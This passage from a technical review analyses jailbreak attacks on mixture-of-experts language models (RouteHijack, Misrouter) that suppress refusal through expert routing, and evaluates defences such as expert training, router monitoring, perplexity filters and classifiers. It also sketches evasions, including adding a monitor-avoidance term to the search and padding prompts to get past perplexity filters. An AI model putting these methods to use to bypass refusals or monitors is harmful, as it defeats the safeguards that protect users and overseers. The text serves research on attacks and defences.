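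Removing individual terms from the attack provides a partial test. Without the refusal penalty, Hunyuan's ASR falls to 17.8%, the largest drop of any model, as the delayed-shift account predicts. But removing the promotion term also affects Hunyuan most, lowering its ASR to 41.3%. This is odd because the full attack raised the promoted experts' probability by only 2.58%, and the term acts only at the boundary token.

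One possible reason is that a search without the promotion term would have found a suffix that lowered this probability. In that case, the term's effect should be measured against that suffix, because a comparison with no suffix understates it. The drop could also be partly chance, since each figure seems to come from a single search. Hunyuan generates reasoning text before its answer, so the routing at its boundary token may have little influence on the final answer.

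### RouteHijack with terms removed

The averages over all seven models show how much the attack depends on each combination of terms:

| Terms in the objective | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None (request alone) | 7.1% |
| Promotion and refusal penalty | 7.1% |
| Suppression and promotion | 29.1% |
| Suppression and refusal penalty | 50.2% |
| All three | 69.3% |
| Refusal penalty alone | Not reported |

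An objective with only the suppression and promotion terms doesn't target any output words, but it still raised the ASR by 22 points over the bare requests. This version also beat GCG on five of the seven models, including Qwen3, where it reached 30.3% and GCG scored zero. So a better output target can't fully explain the attack's success. But on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, this version reached only 40.9%, far below GCG's 78.6%.

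Removing suppression brought the average back to the level of the bare requests. On six of the seven models, more than half of the answers were disordered or unrelated to the request, rather than refusals. Xu and Belguith say that the search compensated by pushing too much probability onto a few compliance-associated experts. That explanation fits poorly with the promotion term, which stops rewarding added probability above a threshold. The refusal penalty may be the cause instead, because gibberish also keeps that penalty low.

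No such collapse was reported for Mixtral, whose ASR fell from 75.1% to 32.8%. It is therefore the only model where the drop can be attributed with some confidence to losing suppression.

A run with the refusal penalty alone is missing. A success rate of 60% in that run would mean that the routing terms add only about 9 points, while a rate of 10% would mean that the attack depends on combining them with the penalty.

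Other runs suggest that the penalty alone would do poorly on some models. When Xu and Belguith targeted 10% of the experts instead of 20%, the ASR on Qwen1.5-MoE fell from 87.2% to 7.9%. On Phi-3.5-MoE it fell to 3.2%, the same as with no attack. The refusal penalty was presumably still in place, so these rates should have stayed higher if it could work alone. But the routing terms may have interfered. If the promotion threshold stayed the same, half as many experts had to reach the same combined probability, and concentrating routing like that can produce gibberish.

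The choice of experts matters too. ASR is much lower with prompt-based labels, which would be hard to explain if the output term alone caused the attack's success.

All of these results still fit the hidden-state explanation. Suppose that a search lowers the scores of a set $R$ of refusal-associated experts. Each score is $z_i = w_i \cdot x$, so their sum is

$$\sum_{i \in R} z_i = \left(\sum_{i \in R} w_i\right) \cdot x$$

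Lowering this sum reduces the hidden state's component along one fixed direction, the sum of the experts' router vectors. This resembles the steering methods that suppress refusal in dense models. If the direction overlaps with the model's representation of refusal, the attack could weaken refusal even when the layer keeps using the same experts. Well-chosen experts would then help because their router vectors point in a useful direction.

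### Misrouter's routing loss

The runs that test Misrouter's objectives separately on Qwen1.5-MoE come closer to separating the effect of routing from that of output. The table shows their AdvBench results alongside those of the hand-designed prompts that Fei and colleagues tested on the same model.

| Attack | Routing loss (lower is closer to Misrouter's target) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95 | 0% |
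| Output only | 3.91 | 76% |
| Routing and output together throughout | 3.91 | 88% |
| Routing, then output only | 3.87 | 88% |
| Routing, then both (Misrouter) | 3.78 | 96% |
| FFA | 3.70 | 52% |
| Routing only | 3.52 | 36% |
| WildPrompt | 3.47 | 64% |
| Jailbroken | 3.47 | 40% |

Among the searches that include an output term, the ASR rises as the routing loss falls. Fei and colleagues say this confirms that steering the routing helps Misrouter. But the differences are small. The full attack lowers the routing loss by 0.17 compared with the bare request, about 40% of the reduction that the routing-only search achieves.

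Adding the routing term from the start also raised the ASR from 76% to 88% without changing the rounded routing loss. On StrongREJECT, the ASR rose by 10 points while the loss fell by only 0.02. Some of this may be chance, since 12 points is six requests out of 50. If the gain is real, the routing term must have helped in some way that the loss doesn't capture. It might have led the search to different strings, for example, or changed a few important experts while others moved the opposite way.

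The remaining rows fit a simple routing explanation even less well. WildPrompt and Jailbroken reached the lowest routing losses without any search, but succeeded less often than the output-only search. Fei and colleagues respond that favourable routing isn't enough without an output objective. That is reasonable, but it makes routing at most a contributing cause. The routing loss may also be a poor measure of the routing that matters for refusal.

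The comparison between objectives may not be fair, because the versions may not have had the same number of steps. Fei and colleagues give no step count for GCG either. Their GCG results match the output-only results on both sets of requests, including the routing losses, so the two are probably the same run. They describe GCG as adding its string after the request, while Misrouter puts its string before it. The output-only run may therefore differ from the full method in the string's position as well as in the objective.

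Fei and colleagues also tested a possible defence that changes the routing during the attack by raising the router scores of the experts most active on harmful requests. Misrouter's ASR on AdvBench fell from 96% to 44%, and its routing loss rose to 6.26, compared with 3.95 for an unattacked request. The drop in ASR suggests that routing matters, but the attack still worked on 44% of requests even though the routing, by Misrouter's own measure, was much less favourable than before any attack.

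However, this test doesn't isolate the effect of routing. The researchers pushed the routing well past its starting point instead of restoring it, which may have lowered the ASR by damaging the text. The experts they favoured were also poor targets in the earlier masking test, where removing them gave an ASR of only 14%.

### Changing the hidden state while keeping the routing

A method that suppresses refusal without changing the routing would show that a routing change isn't necessary. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, built one by altering hidden states directly. The router in a layer with $N$ experts computes $N$ scores, so it responds to at most $N$ directions in a hidden state that contains many more numbers. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the router vectors, a change $\delta$ to the hidden state leaves every score in that layer the same when

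$$W\delta = 0$$

The method takes a change that suppresses refusal and removes the part that the router responds to. The altered hidden state can still affect routing in later layers, so Zhang and colleagues apply a similar correction at some of those layers.

Across six mixture-of-experts models, the average attack success rate was 53.3%. Since the method corrects only selected layers, routing may still have changed in the other layers. In a separate test on Mixtral, four existing steering methods succeeded 9.5% of the time on average. This rose to 51.8% when the researchers made the model keep the experts it had selected without steering, so the change in routing had made these attacks less successful.

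The low starting figure conflicts with the results of Marbut and colleagues, whose steering succeeded at least 65% of the time on Mixtral with the routing free to change. They tested every combination of layer and token position to choose the best steering vector, which may explain some of the gap. The two studies' results differ on how much routing changes interfere with steering, but in both, altering hidden states could suppress refusal in Mixtral.

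The hidden-state explanation doesn't require refusal to lie along one direction, and on some models it may not. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that deleting a single direction, taken from the end of the prompt, turned only 4% of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals into coherent answers. Deleting another direction removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Marbut and colleagues did suppress refusal on this model by subtracting a single vector, so the result may depend on how researchers choose and apply the direction.

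Zhang and colleagues also tested whether routing differs much between refusal and compliance. On three models, a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request used more similar sets of experts than refusals of two different requests. They then prefixed ordinary coding and translation requests with text designed to induce refusal. The routing distributions changed by only 0.035 and 0.010 on a scale where 0 means no difference. Routing differed by 0.10 between harmful and harmless requests with matched topics and structure, and by about 0.23 between randomly paired requests. *RASET* describes the same prefix test, so it doesn't add independent support.

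Routing therefore seems to depend more on the subject of a request than on whether the model refuses it. This weakens the routing explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an average over all experts can hide a large change in a few important ones.

### Attention as a rival mechanism

A suffix that follows the request can affect the boundary token only through attention, so a change in attention is the obvious rival explanation to check. In dense models, which have no router, Hu and colleagues found that attention to the harmful request fell with GCG, AutoDAN (which refines whole prompts), and a method that fills the context with example conversations. When they replaced parts of finished jailbreak prompts with a placeholder, attention to the request recovered and the attacks succeeded less often.

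That test changes the whole prompt, so it can't show that attention was the cause. Hu and colleagues also changed attention directly, by concentrating it on fewer input tokens, and this reduced the ASR. But they acknowledge that the model's attention may have either returned to the harmful request or concentrated on the jailbreak text and missed the request. Only the first possibility would support their explanation.

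Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced GCG's success to information flowing from the suffix to the last few marker tokens before the answer. Suffixes that worked on more requests dominated those tokens more strongly, and an intervention targeting this effect at least halved the attack's success. The intervention provides stronger causal evidence than a correlation would, and it concerns the same part of the input where RouteHijack measures routing.

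RouteHijack's routing shift could be a side effect of the same process. If the suffix dominates the boundary token's hidden state, the router receives less information about the harmful request. A router that responds mainly to subject matter would then select different experts, and the model might comply simply because it no longer detects the harm.

Neither routing preprint measures attention, but Xu and Belguith suggest that their longest suffix worked less well than a slightly shorter one because the extra tokens drew attention away from the request. Hu and colleagues found that such a loss of attention accompanies success. The two accounts conflict unless a moderate loss helps an attack and a larger one leaves the model with too little information about the request to answer it.

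### Experiments that would decide between the explanations

The most direct experiment would restore the original routing while leaving the adversarial suffix in place. Write $A(s, r)$ for the ASR with suffix $s$ and forced routing $r$, where $r_s$ is the routing that the suffix produces and $r_0$ is the routing without it. The attack's total gain then splits into two parts:

$$A(s, r_s) - A(\varnothing, r_0) = \left[A(s, r_s) - A(s, r_0)\right] + \left[A(s, r_0) - A(\varnothing, r_0)\right]$$

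Restoring the original routing divides an attack's gain in attack success rate (ASR) into the part that disappears and the part that remains. Suppose an attack raises the ASR from 7% to 69%. If restoring the routing lowers it to 15%, the change in routing accounts for 54 of the 62 percentage points gained. If the ASR stays at 60%, the change in routing accounts for only 9.

The original routing for the answer is hard to define, because without the suffix the model would write a refusal. One solution is to give a second copy of the model the same request and partial answer without the suffix. The experiment would then make the attacked model use that copy's experts and routing weights at each new token. For Misrouter, it would also have to restore the routing of the request's tokens, because the adversarial string comes before them. The reverse experiment would impose the attack's routing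 on a request without the suffix, to test whether the routing change alone is enough for the attack to succeed.

The output-target explanation could be tested by repeating the search with randomly chosen experts, keeping the number suppressed and promoted in each layer, the refusal penalty and the number of steps the same. If the ASR stayed near 69%, the experts' labels wouldn't matter. If it fell to the level of the penalty alone, which also needs to be measured, the choice of experts would matter. The test couldn't separate the routing explanation from the hidden-state one, because refusal-associated experts may also supply better directions in the hidden state.

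Comparing a dense model with a matched mixture-of-experts model would show how much of the success depends on having a router. Researchers would train both on the same data, give them the same safety training, and attack each with the refusal penalty alone and with an objective based on hidden states. If these attacks did as well on both models as RouteHijack does on the mixture-of-experts model, expert routing would add little to the explanation. This experiment would need the most resources because it requires training new models, while the others could use the open-weight models that both teams have already attacked.

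## Defences and how well they have been tested

A defence against routing-level attacks can retrain the experts, change how the router selects them, monitor the router's scores, or check the model's input and output text. Fei and colleagues tried two defences against Misrouter. The others have been tested only against different attacks or have not yet been tested.

How well a defence performs in a test also depends on whether the attacker adapts to it. A suffix optimised on the original model may fail on the defended one just because the weights have changed, and a new search on the defended model might still find one that works.

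### Training the routed experts

In one trial, Fei and colleagues gave extra safety training to the experts that the router rarely selects on harmful requests, assuming that these are the weakly aligned ones. The other trial, described earlier, raised the router scores of the experts most active on harmful requests.

| Defence | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, StrongREJECT | Routing loss, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
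| None | 96.0% | 80.0% | 3.78 |
| Safety training for rarely selected experts | 30.0% | 26.7% | 3.64 |
| Higher scores for experts active on harmful requests | 44.0% | 41.7% | 6.26 |

The paper concludes that both defences offer limited mitigation and do not substantially reduce the attack success rate (ASR). Its results don't support the second claim. If the AdvBench sample had 50 requests, successful attacks fell from 48 to 15 with expert training and to 22 with higher scores, far larger drops than chance would produce. "Limited" is still a fair description, because even with expert training the model answers three in ten harmful requests, which is unsafe.

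The routing loss hardly changed after expert training, so Misrouter's strings apparently still produced the intended routing. The training probably worked by changing what the experts did with the tokens routed to them.

Fei and colleagues say that both defences have drawbacks, in training or in general ability, but report no utility measurements with these results. They also don't say whether they searched for new strings on the defended models. If they did, the defences are considerably better than the paper suggests, but if they reused the old strings, an attacker who searches again might recover much of the lost success. The undefended figures match the results on Qwen1.5-MoE, so both trials probably used only that model.

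Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, developed a more selective form of expert training called RASA. They pair a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that succeeds. For each expert $e$ in layer $l$, they compute

$$\Delta_{l,e} = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{selected} \mid \text{plain request})$$

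Experts with a high value are compliance-associated, although Liang and colleagues call them "safety-critical", a term that other researchers use for experts that support refusal. RASA takes the top 10–15% in each layer and trains them to refuse the jailbreaks while the router stays frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like the plain request. If $\bar p$ is the average routing distribution in a layer, the router's loss over $M$ layers is

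$$L_{\text{router}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{l=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\bar p^{(l)}_{\text{plain}} \,\|\, \bar p^{(l)}_{\text{jailbreak}}\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

The router stays frozen at first to prevent what Liang and colleagues call an alignment shortcut. If all the weights train at once, the router can reduce the loss by learning to send jailbreak prompts to experts that already produce refusals. The experts that produced the harmful answers then remain unchanged, and a different prompt can still activate them.

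To test for the shortcut, they forced trained versions of OLMoE to use the original model's routing while reading the prompt. The table gives the share of answers that a GPT-4o-mini judge rated harmless:

| Jailbreak | Original model | All parameters trained | Same, original routing | RASA | Same, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack (reversed text) | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
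| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasive rewording | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Ordinary safety training therefore depends partly on rerouting, although the trained experts still do better than the original ones with the same routing. However, the comparison favours RASA because its routing had moved much less from the original, so restoring the original routing changed less. The test also forces the fully trained experts to process tokens they didn't receive during training, which could cause some of their larger drop.

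It is less clear that RASA has to train these particular experts. Restoring their original weights cut harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring an equal number of random experts cut them only to 92%. But most of the random experts would never have changed in training, so restoring them would do little whichever experts RASA had chosen. Models in which random experts were trained from the start provide a better test. They resisted the jailbreak used in training just as well as RASA's models and usually resisted the others better, but their refusal rate on harmless requests was 22 to 72 percentage points higher. The choice of experts thus seems to matter more for avoiding unnecessary refusals than for protection.

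RASA's side effects are smaller but still noticeable. After training on all three jailbreaks, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 24% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look sensitive, up from 5%. Its scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks stayed about the same. The near-perfect results required training on all three jailbreaks. When RASA trained Qwen3 only on persuasive rewording, 0% of the model's answers were harmless under FlipAttack and 6% under DeepInception.

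Liang and colleagues ran the test most relevant to RouteHijack, an adaptive GCG-style search whose objective rewarded compliance and penalised selection of the experts that RASA had trained. The attacker had the defended model's weights and knew how the defence worked. The attack success rate was 85% on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary safety training and 12% after RASA. This is the best evidence so far that training experts can protect a model against suffixes that target routing, but it comes from one attack on one small model.

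RouteHijack might do worse against RASA if its suffix was prepared on the original model, because the suffix would steer tokens towards compliance-associated experts, many of which RASA has since trained to refuse. An attacker with the defended weights might do better by labelling the experts again and looking for others, and RouteHijack's penalty on refusal words might also help.

### Training the shared experts

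Shared experts process every token, so no change in routing can switch them off. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) uses them to make refusal less dependent on the router. It attaches small trainable matrices to the shared experts and trains only those, on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This changes at most 0.25% of a model's parameters. A variant, SEAL++, also penalises changes to neurons that were already more active on harmful requests.

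The table gives the ASR for plain harmful requests and for a collection of mostly hand-written jailbreaks:

| Model | Plain requests, original | Plain requests, SEAL | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% | 8.5% | 70.1% | 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% | 31.9% | 24.0% |

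SEAL helps on all four models, but much less against jailbreaks than against plain requests. A shared expert always runs, but its output depends on the hidden state it receives. An adversarial string can change that state through attention, so the model may still fail to refuse.

GateBreaker found that refusals in Qwen1.5-MoE depend mainly on shared experts, which makes the results on this model surprisingly modest. Training the shared experts still worked better than training routed experts. With about the same number of trainable parameters, training three routed experts lowered the ASR on plain requests to 22.2%, while training the shared experts under SEAL++ lowered it to 13.1%. Training both kinds lowered it to 8.2%.

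The preprint also reports a small GCG test on 50 AdvBench requests. GCG raised the ASR from 28% to 40% on the undefended model and from 6% to 14% with SEAL++, but the ASR stayed at 8% with SEAL. Meng and colleagues don't name the model or say whether they ran the search on the defended versions. GCG added only six successes even without a defence, so the test gives little evidence of how SEAL would perform against a strong suffix. Meng and colleagues did not test RouteHijack or Misrouter.

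Meng and colleagues also disabled neurons linked to safety in the routed experts, as an attacker with the weights could do. On Qwen3.5, the ASR was then higher with SEAL than without it, at 13.2% versus 5.9% for plain requests and 49.1% versus 38.2% for jailbreaks. They suggest that the training may have altered the routing, and that this model's shared expert is too small to make up for the loss. Text can't disable neurons, but a routing-level attack tries to get a similar effect by moving tokens away from refusal-associated experts. SEAL might therefore make Qwen3.5 easier to attack this way, but only a direct test could settle this.

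Meng and colleagues report that the defence lowers the average score on five benchmarks by at most 1.4 points. That is hard to verify, because two of their tables give different averages for the undefended GLM model, 61.5% and 58.5%. They also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which were the main drawback of RASA.

The preprint's abstract reports an attack success rate of 4.8% when SEAL is combined with "router-level defenses", but that figure comes from an experiment that trained the routed experts together with the shared ones and left the router unchanged. The preprint leaves combining SEAL with router hardening to future work. Models without shared experts, such as Mixtral, can't use SEAL.

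### Changing the router

Hardening only the router leaves unsafe experts in place. If an expert still produces harmful answers, the defence has to keep every harmful request away from it, including requests that use attacks its designers haven't seen.

Liang and colleagues ran only the router half of RASA, which trains the router to treat jailbreaks like refused requests. This didn't restore refusal on OLMoE, where the share of harmless answers fell from 47% to 18% under FlipAttack and from 10% to 8% under DeepInception. The result also counts against the idea that jailbreaks work simply by changing the routing, although neither of these jailbreaks targets the router.

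They also tested SafeMoE, which during fine-tuning keeps a model's routing on harmful inputs close to that of a safety-trained reference model. It raised Qwen3's share of harmless answers only slightly, to between 8% and 13% depending on the jailbreak. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because SafeMoE is designed to preserve existing refusals during fine-tuning, not to stop jailbreaks that already work.

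Raising selected router scores, as Fei and colleagues did, is simpler because it requires no training:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \gamma \quad \text{for experts in the chosen set}$$

If $\gamma$ is large enough, the router selects these experts for every token, so they effectively become shared experts. The change also applies to harmless requests, so ordinary answers may get worse as protection improves.

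Route disabling stops the router from using selections of experts that lead to harmful answers. Jiang and colleagues outline this idea in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, which searched for such routes. A list of blocked routes would have to be very long, because a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections, and the unsafe ones may differ from request to request. Blocking individual experts is more practical, but it also makes them unavailable for ordinary text. This could make the model less capable in general, since benchmark scores fell when te Lintelo and colleagues switched off experts.

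The nearest test used SteerMoE as a defence, lowering the router scores of experts that are unusually active on unsafe prompts. In Liang and colleagues' tests, this did not measurably reduce performance on general benchmarks, but it raised the share of harmless answers by only two to four percentage points on OLMoE and Qwen3. Stronger suppression might protect better but reduce general performance more.

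Xu and Belguith instead suggest training with a penalty for concentrating refusal in a few experts. An attacker would then have to move tokens away from many more experts, including ones needed for fluent language. They haven't tested the idea, and it may not work. Mixtral's refusals already involve neurons in most of its experts, yet RouteHijack succeeded against it on three-quarters of requests.

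### Monitoring router scores

Xu and Belguith also propose a small classifier that would read the router scores at the boundary token and stop suspicious requests before the model starts to answer. The model already computes these scores, so the check would add little computation. They did not build the classifier, and Meng and colleagues' September 2026 comparison of defences doesn't include one like it. The closest existing component is te Lintelo and colleagues' classifier, which detects harmful requests from which experts the router selects but wasn't designed to detect adversarial suffixes.

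Xu and Belguith base the proposal on RouteHijack's effect at the boundary token, where it often cuts the probability of refusal-associated experts by more than 25%. The average cut exceeded 25% for five of the seven models. A monitor that flags large drops would probably miss most attacks on the other two, Phi-3.5-MoE and Hunyuan-A13B.

The 25% is also measured against the same request without the suffix. A monitor has only the prompt the user sent, so it has to determine whether the scores are unusual for that kind of prompt, which is difficult because routing varies so much with subject matter. A monitor trained mainly on everyday questions might therefore flag a harmless request about an unusual subject or in a rare language.

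Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, and a monitor catches 95% of them while flagging 1% of ordinary prompts. It would flag 95 attacks and 999 ordinary prompts, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. An operator could send flagged prompts to a slower check instead of blocking them, but the defence would then depend on that check.

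There are also attacks that a routing monitor can't detect. *RASET* reports an average ASR of 50.5% over five models from fine-tuning selected experts while largely preserving the routing, but this requires changing the weights, which an outside user can't do. The output-only search on Qwen1.5-MoE is more relevant to text-only attacks. It usually succeeded while barely changing Misrouter's routing loss.

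An attacker who knows about the monitor could include it in the search. If $D(s)$ is the monitor's suspicion score for a string $s$, the new objective would be

$$L'(q, s) = L(q, s) + c\,D(s)$$

The positive weight $c$ sets how strongly the search prioritises avoiding detection. A routing-level attack has to change the routing, so the routing and detection terms would conflict and the attack might become weaker. The attacker could then reduce the weight on routing and rely more on output words. A monitor might therefore stop RouteHijack but leave GCG largely unaffected.

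### Filtering and altering the text

Text-level defences don't need access to the router and work the same way for sparse and dense models. Researchers developed perplexity filters and randomised smoothing against strings like GCG's, and many services use classifiers to check requests or answers. Neither Xu and Belguith nor Fei and colleagues report tests of these defences when they discuss countermeasures. Their attacks use the same kind of token search as GCG, so they should share some of its weaknesses.

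A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is high. Suppose a ten-token request has a perplexity of 5 and the ten-token adversarial suffix after it has a perplexity of 2,000. The whole prompt then has a perplexity of 100, which is easy to detect. If the attacker adds 480 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 5, the total falls to about 5.6. A filter can counter this by checking short stretches of the prompt separately, but it will then also flag more code, product numbers and misspelled text.

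Neither routing objective penalises unnatural text, so a perplexity filter should catch many of the current strings. An attacker could add perplexity to the objective, but that would leave fewer tokens to choose from and probably lower the success rate. The attacker could also use fluent hand-designed prompts such as FFA, which alone did much better than Misrouter alone on commercial services. A filter for unnatural text would therefore mostly block the weaker attack.

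Randomised smoothing makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the model's behaviour on the majority of them. It works if the changes disrupt the adversarial string more easily than the request. With seven copies, if each has a 20% chance of still producing a harmful answer, a majority will do so only about 3% of the time. If the chance is 60%, a majority will do so about 71% of the time, so the defence would make things worse.

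Random character changes may or may not stop routing-level strings from working. A changed character can alter how the text splits into tokens, and top-K selection can turn a small change in the hidden state into a different set of experts. But RouteHijack's universal suffixes work on new requests and often on related models, so they don't depend on one exact routing pattern. Researchers could test this with little computation by measuring the ASR after random character changes. Using the defence with seven copies takes about seven times the computation, and the changes can also damage ordinary prompts. An attacker could respond by optimising the string on randomly altered copies, with a similar increase in computation.

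Classifiers are a more obvious obstacle to the published attacks. Both routing preprints mainly use Llama Guard to count successes. If a service blocked every answer that Llama Guard labels unsafe, Misrouter's measured attack success rate would fall to zero by definition, and RouteHijack's would fall sharply. The published averages therefore apply to models without an output filter.

Llama Guard may not stop all the harm. The published rates leave out harmful answers that it fails to recognise, and Liang and colleagues did not use it as a second judge because earlier work had found that it misses many successful jailbreaks. An output filter also blocks some harmless answers, and services that show text as the model writes it have to check unfinished answers.

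The harmful request usually remains readable beside the adversarial string, which helps an input classifier. But the classifier is also a model, so an attacker can search for strings that fool it. The attacks in *Claudini* got new harmful queries past OpenAI's safety classifier, but they needed full access to its weights and a separate search for each query. To get past both the classifier and the target model, a single string would have to fool the classifier and also steer the target's routing. Nobody has shown this for RouteHijack or Misrouter, and an attacker who can't inspect the classifier would have to rely on transfer.
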